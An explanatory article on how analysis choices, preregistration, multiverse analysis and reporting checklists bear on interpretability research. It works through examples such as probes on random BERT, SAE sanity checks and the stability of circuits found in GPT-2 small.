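# Researcher degrees of freedom, preregistration and reporting checklists in interpretability research

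## The choices in an interpretability study and the tools for disciplining them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network's internal numbers represent and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. The field relies largely on experiments, and every experiment involves choices of data, method and measure that another competent researcher could have made differently. Psychologists faced the same problem in the replication crisis of the 2010s. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies, the effects averaged half their original size, as Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020) recount in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*. Three tools for disciplining such choices came out of that crisis or became more widely used because of it: preregistration, multiverse analysis and the reporting checklist. The evidence on how much interpretability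 research needs these tools dates mostly from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from preprints on small models.

### The methods, on one example

A language model is a network that processes text in pieces called tokens (roughly, words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should assign "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the model does this.

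The network passes the text through a stack of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes at a given point inside it, such as one layer and one token, while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from those numbers, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not be using it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A researcher who finds a feature that is active on "keys", "dogs" and "senators" may well label it "plural noun".

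Researchers interfere with the network to learn what it uses. In ablation, they remove a component's activation. In patching, they replace it with the activation from another input. For example, they might run the model on "The keys to the cabinet", patch in an activation from "The key to the cabinet", and check whether the model still favours "are" over "is". In steering, they add a vector to the activations to change behaviour. A "plural" vector, for instance, should push the model towards "are" after a singular subject. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces the behaviour. Here it might be a handful of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry the plural from "keys" to where the verb comes.

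### Ten places to choose

Suppose the claim is that one SAE feature encodes the plural and that the network needs this feature to predict "are". The table lists the choices researchers make when testing this claim, with a few options at each stage that a reviewer would probably accept.

| Stage | Some defensible options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | small, medium or large member of one model family | 3 |
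| Dataset | sentence pairs from a template; pairs written by another model; sentences from newspapers | 3 |
| Token position | the subject noun; the last word before the verb | 2 |
| Layer | any of four layers near the middle | 4 |
| Method settings | ablate the feature to zero; set it to its average; patch in its value from the singular twin of the sentence | 3 |
| Feature selection | the feature that best separates plural from singular; the one whose automatic label mentions plurals | 2 |
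| Baseline | a random feature; the most active other feature; the same analysis on a network with random weights | 3 |
| Metric | fall in the probability of "are"; fall in its lead over "is" | 2 |
| Threshold | any statistically significant fall; a fall of 10%; a fall of half | 3 |
| Examples shown | the strongest cases; a random draw; a spread from weak to strong | – |

The random-weights network in the baseline row is a computational null, a comparison network that is known to lack the mechanism and goes through the same analysis. The choice in the last row doesn't change any numbers, but it can change what a reader believes, since the ten sentences that activate a feature most may all contain plural nouns while the next thousand do not.

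A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, from data to metric. The rows from model to metric multiply to 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 2,592 specifications. Newspaper sentences have no singular counterparts, so patching cannot be used with them, and removing that combination leaves 2,304. With three possible thresholds, these give 6,912 verdicts. The list omits the size of the SAE's dictionary, the random seed of its training and the number of sentences. Because the options multiply, a few at each stage are enough to produce thousands of specifications. *Preregistration*, a chapter of the textbook *Experimentology*, gives a simpler example in which five decisions with five options each produce 3,125 analyses.

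Having many possible specifications is a problem only if they give different results. Choices like these do change results of the kinds the field publishes, and a reader who sees only one specification cannot tell whether the others would give the same result.

### Why nobody has to cheat

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices that a researcher could defensibly have made differently and that can change the result. One of its examples comes from about 30 articles in a psychology journal, which used different rules to discard reaction times that were too fast. Some removed the fastest 2.5%, some removed everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others removed anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each of these rules is defensible, so a researcher can justify whichever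 one gives the result they prefer.

"False-Positive Psychology" reports the same experiment twice. In the short version, 20 students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental tune, and those who heard the Beatles were, by their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the song does nothing) was 0.040, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Every sentence of the short version was true, but the long version adds that there were 34 students and a third song, that the experimenters checked the results after every ten or so participants, that they had collected ten other measures, and that the p-value was 0.33 without an adjustment for the age of each student's father.

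Simmons and colleagues attribute selective analysis to ambiguity about the best choice and the ordinary wish for a finding, not to malice. Liu and colleagues interviewed nine researchers about studies they had published, and the results are consistent with that explanation. When these researchers had tried an alternative analysis, 45% of the time they were looking for a better-looking result. In 30% of cases the planned analysis had turned out to be faulty or impossible, and in 16% they wanted to check that a conclusion held up. The interviews give little evidence of how common each motive is in science at large, because the nine participants were volunteers and mostly junior, but they do show that unreported analyses can have innocent causes.

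Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, extended the argument to researchers who run only one analysis. A test *T* on data *y* also depends on φ, the set of choices that settle the test's details. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, she computes *T*(*y*; φ), and the p-value has its usual meaning. If she fishes for a result, she computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither. They compute *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), a single test whose details depend on the data they saw. The paths fork because other data would have led to another analysis, even if the researcher only ever ran one.

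In the agreement study, the researcher might look at some activations, notice that the plural shows up most clearly at the last word before the verb, and test there. If it had shown up most clearly at the noun, she would have tested there instead, with equally good reason. She ran only one test, but its p-value is valid only if she would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken remark that the researchers they criticise say they picked only one analysis for the data they had, but never claim to have settled every detail beforehand. Picking only one analysis doesn't answer this criticism, because they might have picked a different one if the data had been different.

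### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose that there is nothing to find, and that each test has a probability *a* of a false positive. Then each test correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − *a*, and if *k* tests are independent, all of them correctly find nothing with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

For *k* = 20 independent tests at a significance threshold of *a* = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive when there are no real effects is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) illustrates this with a well-known cartoon in which someone who believes that jelly beans of any colour cause acne tests 20 colours one by one and finds a "significant" link for green. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the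 number of tests, so each colour would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

Different specifications of one study are not independent, though. They reuse the same data, so a chance pattern that produces a false positive under one specification tends to do so under similar ones, and the formula for independent tests overstates the risk. At the extreme, running the same test twenty times on the same data carries the same 5% chance of a false positive as running it once. The risk can still be large when specifications are correlated. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 datasets with no real effect and allowed a researcher four freedoms: choosing between two correlated outcomes or averaging them, adding ten observations per group if the first test was not significant, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. At least one analysis was significant in 60.7% of the datasets.

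Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, used hospital records to measure how often trying many specifications produces a false positive. They listed 48 specifications for testing whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect complications, then replaced the real outcomes with random ones. If the tests had been independent, about 91% of datasets would have produced at least one false positive. Because the tests were correlated, the actual figure was lower, at 70% with 100 patients and 76% with 3,000. Their adjustment accounts for this correlation. The researcher shuffles the data many times to break any real link, runs all the specifications on each shuffle and records the smallest p-value. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the smallest from the real data.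 In an example they cite, a p-value of 0.0034 linking breakfast cereal to the conception of boys rose to 0.28 when the adjustment covered all the foods in the survey.

The problems so far all concern chance, which is probably the smaller part of the problem for interpretability. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and little measurement error. Interpretability researchers can often reduce sampling noise by running a network on as many sentences as they like. But if two specifications give different results because they measure different things, neither more sentences nor a corrected p-value will reconcile them.

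### Preregistration: fixing one path

Exploratory research looks for hypotheses, whereas confirmatory research tests one that the researcher fixed beforehand. Browsing an SAE's dictionary for a feature that seems to represent plurality is exploration, and is legitimate. It becomes a problem when researchers present the resulting hypothesis as though it had come first and test it on the same sentences that suggested it.

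A preregistration is a timestamped plan of hypotheses, methods and decision rules that researchers fix before seeing the results. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it turns φ(*y*) back into φ. For the agreement study, the plan would name the layer, the token position, the rule for picking the feature and the fall in probability that counts as success. The plan need not cover everything, and the researcher may explore as much as she likes afterwards, because readers can see where the plan stopped. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan and the journal accepts the paper before the results exist, which removes the temptation to publish only successes. When data are plentiful, an easier related method is to explore one part of the data, write down the hypothesis, and test it on a part that nobody has touched. The *Experimentology* chapter calls this the gold standard for such cases.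 It suits interpretability because a researcher can usually get more sentences, although new sentences do not test the choice of layer or metric.

Rubin doubts that the plan gives readers anything they need. It provides what he calls historical transparency, a record of what the researchers intended. He argues that readers judging a result need contemporary transparency, which means the reasons for the present choices, the data and code, and a demonstration that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. He also thinks the line between exploratory and confirmatory work is badly drawn. In his view, a hypothesis already in the literature did not come from the data, so it hardly matters that the researcher found it only after seeing her results.

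The argument is sound, but only if a reader actually inspects the alternatives. Simmons and colleagues had already rejected posting data as a solution for this reason. They argued that readers should not have to download a dataset and run analyses to discover that the result depends on the father's age. Whether preregistration works as promised in practice is an empirical question. Even a plan followed exactly gives the result of only one specification, and that result may still be fragile, as Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis. For example, a researcher can commit to layer 6 in advance without having a better reason to choose it than layer 7.

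### Multiverse analysis: showing many paths

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher declares a set of defensible specifications, runs every one and reports all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and tried the method on a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The published p-value in the first study was 0.012. Steegen and colleagues listed five ways to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to decide who is single, and six combinations of rules for excluding participants. Of the 180 resulting combinations, 60 are internally inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

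In a second, larger study, 88 of 210 combinations did. The full grid of results was more useful than this count because it showed that much of the variation came from one ambiguous survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which a reasonable person could classify as either single or committed. A better question in the next survey could fix this. An interpretability multiverse could help in the same way if, say, all the disagreement came from the choice of layer.

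Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a similar method, the specification curve, in 2020. As Short and colleagues describe it, the researcher plots every result above the choices that produced it, and puts more emphasis on a statistical test of all the results together. Mandl and colleagues see a weakness in testing whether the median effect is zero. If the collection contains one sound analysis of a real effect and 99 unsuitable ones, the median will be zero.

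Their example shows how much the result of a multiverse analysis depends on which specifications it includes. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible options, which would pass peer review on their own, from equivalent options, which can be expected to answer the same question equally well. In the agreement study, ablating the feature to zero tests roughly whether the network can manage without it, while patching in the singular value tests whether the feature carries the difference between singular and plural. Both are defensible, but if their results disagree, the disagreement might reveal something about the network rather than show that the finding is fragile. Since choosing the specifications is itself a researcher degree of freedom, Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the multiverse too.

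When the results are numbers, a histogram is enough to compare them. Circuits and lists of features are sets, which researchers usually compare using the Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Identical sets score 1 and disjoint sets score 0. Suppose one specification returns attention heads A, B, C and D as the circuit, and another returns C, D, E and F. They share two of the six heads that appear in either circuit, so the overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33, even though each circuit shares half its heads with the other. The score also depends on the size of the circuits. Two circuits that each contain 90 of a network's 100 components cannot score below 0.8, even if their components were chosen at random.

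Adding more specifications does not resolve non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. A multiverse analysis may then give the same answer under every specification, even though a rival explanation would also have passed every test.

### Checklists: disclosing the path taken

A reporting checklist is a fixed list of items that authors must disclose or answer when they submit or publish. Simmons and colleagues proposed an early version for psychology, with six requirements. Authors should decide when to stop collecting data before they start, and report the rule. They should collect at least 20 observations per condition or justify having fewer, list every variable they collected, and report every condition they ran, including the failures. If they exclude observations or adjust for another variable, they should also report the result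 without the exclusion or adjustment. Simmons and colleagues also proposed four guidelines for reviewers. One is to be more tolerant of untidy results, because they argued that demanding perfect ones partly drives researchers to exploit their freedom.

Applied to the agreement study, the list would require the researcher to report how many layers she tried, how many features she looked at before settling on one, what the ablation did on the sentences she dropped, and how she picked the examples in the figure. It leaves her free to do the research however she thinks best, which makes it by far the least burdensome of the three tools. If she must list every layer she tried, leaving out an inconvenient one becomes a false statement rather than a minor omission. The list works only if editors and reviewers enforce it, as Simmons and colleagues concede, and it will not stop someone who is willing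 to lie. It also does not solve the file-drawer problem, since authors fill in the form only for the experiments they submit.

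## Findings from an untrained network

Researchers can see how much of a finding comes from the analysis itself by running the analysis on something that cannot contain the effect. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the scan whose signal seemed to follow the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places it tested.

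### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model from Google. Its authors gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing about language, and passed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens at every layer, then ran two analyses that researchers commonly use on trained networks.

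First, they reduced each layer's activations to principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and tested whether each component correlated with the sentence's sentiment (positive or negative). Some combinations of layer and component gave p-values below 0.05. Then they trained a probe on each layer to predict the sentiment, and it did better than chance on sentences left out of its training.

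The correlations are easy to explain. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough for a p-value of 0.05. Suppose a researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers. Even if none is related to sentiment, an average of 30 of the 600 tests (5%) will be significant. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, which requires a correlation of about 0.22. The authors left out the correction on purpose, to show what an uncorrected analysis returns, and they do not expect their weak correlations to survive it.

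A correction would not remove the probe's success, because it is probably not luck. Random weights still turn the same input into the same output. The word "awful" enters the network as the same vector every time, and the averaged activations keep some trace of the words in the sentence. Since "awful" is more common in negative reviews, a probe can learn to use that trace, and it will work on new reviews too. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has computed anything about sentiment. To avoid that mistake, researchers need to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on random ones, rather than with 50%.

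### Picking the best layer

When a researcher tries every layer and reports the best, luck can raise the reported probe accuracy. Suppose a sentiment probe is tested on 100 sentences, half of them positive, and the activations contain no information about sentiment. The probe is then guessing, so its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 percentage points. The highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 12 independent layers will average about 50 + 1.63 × 5, or 58%. A single layer has a 2.8% chance of reaching 60%, but the chance that at least one of 12 independent layers does so is about 29%.

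Real layers are not independent, since each one builds on the layer below and the researcher tests them all on the same sentences. If every pair of layers has a correlation of ρ between its accuracies, the expected best is roughly

50 + 1.63 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, this gives 54% instead of 58%, because chance variation shared by all the layers raises or lowers their scores together. Picking the best layer takes advantage only of the differences between them.

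A fresh test set removes the remaining bias. If the researcher picks the layer on the first 100 sentences and measures its accuracy on another 100, the expected accuracy returns to 50%, because the luck that made this layer score best does not carry over. A fresh test set would not remove the random BERT result, since that probe should work about as well on the new sentences as on the old.

### The test against random networks

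*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general test against a computational null. The researcher computes a statistic *T* on the real network, such as the accuracy of a probe. She then gives the network new random weights *B* times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and counts how many random networks do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random networks with *T* at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

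Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real network as one of the draws. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any *B*, but a smaller *B* raises the lowest possible p-value, which is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

This matters when the researcher also tries many layers. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value below 0.0042, which 100 random networks cannot produce. She can avoid the problem by using the best layer's accuracy as *T* and comparing it with the best layer's accuracy in each random network. Mandl and colleagues' adjustment likewise puts every shuffled dataset through the same search as the real one.

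The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the sentiment task, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the gap widened in the later layers. These probes therefore cannot establish that training added something, although a non-significant result does not show that it added nothing.

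In the second task, the probes predicted the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers beat the random networks. They beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always guessed the most common tag.

The third task tested whether a probe on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained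 layers do seem to add some geographic information, although much of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings. The choice of null matters because randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training made any difference, instead of whether the layers add anything to the embeddings.

### Is the probe's success an error at all?

A defender of probing could reply that the probe worked correctly on the random BERT. Random networks carry information about their input, so some trace of the sentiment is present for the probe to detect.

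The paper's authors accept most of this. They write that the layers that failed their part-of-speech test still contain the information, since much of it is available from the embeddings and survives random layers. But they argue that a comparison with guessing mixes what the network computes with what was already in its input, so they are interested in how much better the trained network does than the random one.

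A claim about what a network has learned should rest on how much better a probe scores on the trained network than on an untrained one. This lead matters less to someone who wants a working detector and only needs to know that the probe performs well on new inputs. The lead is also an imperfect measure of computation, because a trained layer that computes the sentiment and discards the individual words could score no higher than a random layer that preserves the words.

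The paper recommends a better test, which uses a property that a probe cannot read directly from the tokens. In the agreement study, a probe at "keys" would probably succeed on an untrained network, because the word alone shows that the subject is plural. At "cabinet", the last word before the verb, that information has to come from an earlier word. If a probe there did better on the trained network than on random networks, that would be better evidence that training taught the network to carry the plural forward.

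### SAE features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for SAEs. They trained SAEs on several versions of each Pythia network, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These included the trained network, the network before training, and versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without the trained embeddings. They also ran a control in which the network was trained but each token was input as fresh random noise, even when the same token appeared again.

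They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them automatically. A language model read examples that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The model was then given examples with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest networks scored relatively low, though. The control suggests that high scores require each word to be represented the same way each time it appears, but do not require a trained network.

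Heap and colleagues were able to separate the networks with a different metric, the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. Entropy is low when one token accounts for nearly all of a feature's activity. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks but mostly stayed low in random ones, where many features responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". A description of such a feature is easy to write and check, which would explain the high scores. Some features of the trained network had both high entropy and an accurate description, and these are better evidence of learning than a high average score. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average description score cannot show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, but they stress that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more.

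### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the direction each feature adds to the reconstructed activations. One baseline had a random decoder that stayed fixed during training, and another had a random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

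The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, averaged over three random seeds. Single-feature probing is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as the language of a text, from one feature. Guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing measures whether swapping feature values can make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

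| SAE | Variance explained | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieves all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. Reporting the best baseline for each metric is like reporting the best layer, and here it makes the baselines look stronger. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons, covering two SAE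 designs, five versions of the baselines and three places in two networks. The fully trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining ones are weak evidence that the baselines equal the fully trained SAEs.

The soft-frozen baseline is also not fully random, because training can still adjust its directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can turn that component in any useful direction. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a component of only about 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so most of the performance does not depend on this leeway.

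Even on a cautious reading, the probing result is damaging, because an SAE with random directions covers most of the distance from 0.50 to the trained SAE's 0.72. The trained score alone would therefore overstate the effect of training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary. With 73,728 features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. A fresh test set would not reveal the problem, because those features would line up with the concept on new sentences too.

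The result also depends on the choice of layer. At layer 12, the frozen decoder scores 0.17 lower than the trained SAE at editing. At layer 19 the gap is 0.02, mainly because the trained SAE's score falls to 0.51. A researcher who tested only layer 19 might conclude that training the decoder makes almost no difference to editing.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were far more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike features in language, but the experiment shows directly that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the features that produced them.

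### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and defines them by treating an explanation *e* as a simplified model of the network. The researcher chooses a set of questions *q*, such as what the network would output if she ablated a certain component. She also chooses which explanations to consider and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation is its average error:

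*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk.

**Estimation error** arises because researchers have a limited number of inputs and runs, so their explanation varies with the sample, the seed and the settings. The paper also counts missing corrections for multiple tests as estimation error, so the salmon and best-layer examples both qualify. All three tools address it. A preregistration can fix the layer or the correction in advance, a multiverse analysis shows the results for the other 11 layers, and a checklist can include a question about how many layers the researcher tried.

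With **misspecification**, even the lowest risk is high, because no explanation under consideration fits the network well. This would happen if a researcher looked for one plural feature in a network that represents the plural with 20 features. A checklist item that requires authors to report the fit would reveal the problem with little effort. A preregistration helps if it sets a minimum fit below which the claim fails. A multiverse analysis limited to single features will produce the same poor fit under every specification, and a researcher still has to recognize that the fit is poor.

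The paper treats **non-identifiability**, a tie for the lowest risk, as the deepest of the four. Its example is a tiny network with an input *X* of 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating either node to 0 leaves the output equal to *X*, because the other node still copies *X*. So A alone, B alone and the two together all count as perfectly faithful circuits, and preferring smaller circuits still leaves A and B tied.

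Preregistered tests of circuit A and circuit B would each succeed here. A multiverse analysis would expose the problem only if some specifications found A and others found B. A checklist can require researchers to report whether they looked for rival circuits, but they would still have to find the rivals themselves. A new experiment is needed to resolve the tie. If the researcher forces A to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if circuit B alone explained its behavior. The same intervention on B rules out A alone, so the remaining explanation is that the network uses both circuits. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

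The probe on the random BERT is an example of the last failure mode, a **mismatch between the measure and the claim**. The researcher measures whether sentiment can be decoded and claims that the network computes it. Testing more specifications does not help, since sentiment may be decodable at every layer. A preregistration can contain the same mismatch, although the reviewers of a registered report might spot it before the experiment runs. The most useful tool is a checklist item for running the same analysis on a random network.

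### What the paper asks researchers to report

The proposed reporting procedure covers all four failures. Researchers should state the behaviour they want to explain, the questions, the explanations they considered and the measure of error. They should report how well the best explanation fits, whether the evidence singles it out, and any others that fit equally well. They should give the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and test the finding against explicit computational nulls. They should also say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. This amounts to a reporting checklist that includes a small multiverse analysis.

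The paper argues that the extra computation is modest. Analyses of an existing network need no retraining, researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and several nulls take a single pass through the network or less. Baselines for SAEs take more computation. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train their three frozen baselines on the same data, with several seeds where feasible. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre GPU, so the baselines would add about 36 hours per seed.

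Some of the nulls that take little compute would not have revealed the problem with findings from the random BERT. One null the paper lists is shuffling the labels, which reduces a probe to guessing, and a probe that reads real word traces from a random network would beat it. Another is rotating the activations at random, which leaves the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe unchanged, so even a trained network could not pass. The choice of null is therefore a researcher degree of freedom. Under the paper's procedure, researchers should report which null they used, but they don't have to name it before they see the results, as they would in a preregistration. The procedure also exempts exploratory work, so readers can't know whether it applies unless the researcher says which kind of study she is doing.

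## Circuit discovery in GPT-2 small under thousands of settings

An interpretability study involves many settings besides the choice of null. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven of them together in a preregistered multiverse analysis of circuit discovery, to measure how often two defensible specifications lead to different written claims about how the same network does the same task.

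The motive for the study was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of the system's general logic. Mahale argues that a circuit is worth filing only if a second analyst would file something compatible. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a 2026 article in The National Law Review.

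### How a program finds a circuit

The network is GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and the task is indirect object identification. The model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary" rather than "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for this task by hand in a 2023 paper, and it has since become the most studied circuit in a language model.

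GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP (a block that processes each token separately). Every component can use the output of the components before it, so researchers draw the network as a graph whose edges are these connections. Mahale's study uses a version of the graph with 32,491 edges, and a circuit is a subset of them.

Automated discovery starts by scoring the edges. The researcher pairs the sentence with a corrupted one that has the same structure but no correct answer, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". She then patches the value from the corrupted sentence into one edge and measures how much this changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John":

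score of edge *e* = *Y*(original sentence, *e* corrupted) − *Y*(original sentence)

Here *Y* is usually the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two names before it converts those scores into probabilities.

Scoring every edge exactly takes millions of runs, so researchers often use a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients. Suppose an edge carries the value 2 on the original sentence and 5 on the corrupted one. At 2, the preference for "Mary" falls by 0.1 for each unit the value rises, so the estimated score is 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3. The estimate is wrong if the slope changes between 2 and 5, so a variant called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points in that range.

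The program averages each edge's score over many sentences and keeps the highest-scoring edges, with a threshold determining how many. ACDC, an older method, instead tries removing edges one at a time and leaves out each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. With either method, the researcher then tests the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

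### The same circuit with different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already shown that the results of the faithfulness test depend heavily on its settings. They listed six choices researchers make when ablating, including what value replaces the original and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same set of choices.

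Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, the scores rose substantially, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%. The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged over sentences before or after computing the percentage. For example, if the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2, averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

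Some of these choices change the question as well as the score. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its workings are known. The program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one edge carries only the positions of the characters. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Setting the value to zero removes the position information. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching, and both answers are correct. An earlier study gave low scores to three discovery methods on this network because they searched with patching, or an approximation to it, while the answer key assumed zero ablation. With a matching key, suitably adapted versions of all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

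In Short and colleagues' terms, the two kinds of ablation are defensible but not equivalent. If a multiverse analysis includes both, differences between their results will therefore count as instability, even when both results are correct.

### The same method with different sentences

A circuit can also change when the method stays fixed and only the sentences vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change with another sample. They reran circuit discovery on 100 new sets of sentences, each drawn at random from their dataset with repeats allowed. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and choosing a year later than one in the prompt.

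Across models and tasks, two circuits from the same model and task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the average was 0.67, roughly the overlap between two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which would require two 20-edge circuits to share at least 18 edges.

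They trace the instability to the edge scores. Even exact scores vary from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of about half the mean, and for edge attribution patching the standard deviation often exceeds the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent sentences still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough for an edge with a very high score, but an edge near the threshold can easily fall on either side of it. Using more sentences would reduce this part of the instability.

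The choice of method also affects which circuit is found. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, one version of integrated gradients produced a circuit of 20 edges and another produced a circuit of 5. Each circuit gave the same output as the full model on about 90% of examples, yet their overlap was 0.042, which corresponds to a single shared edge.

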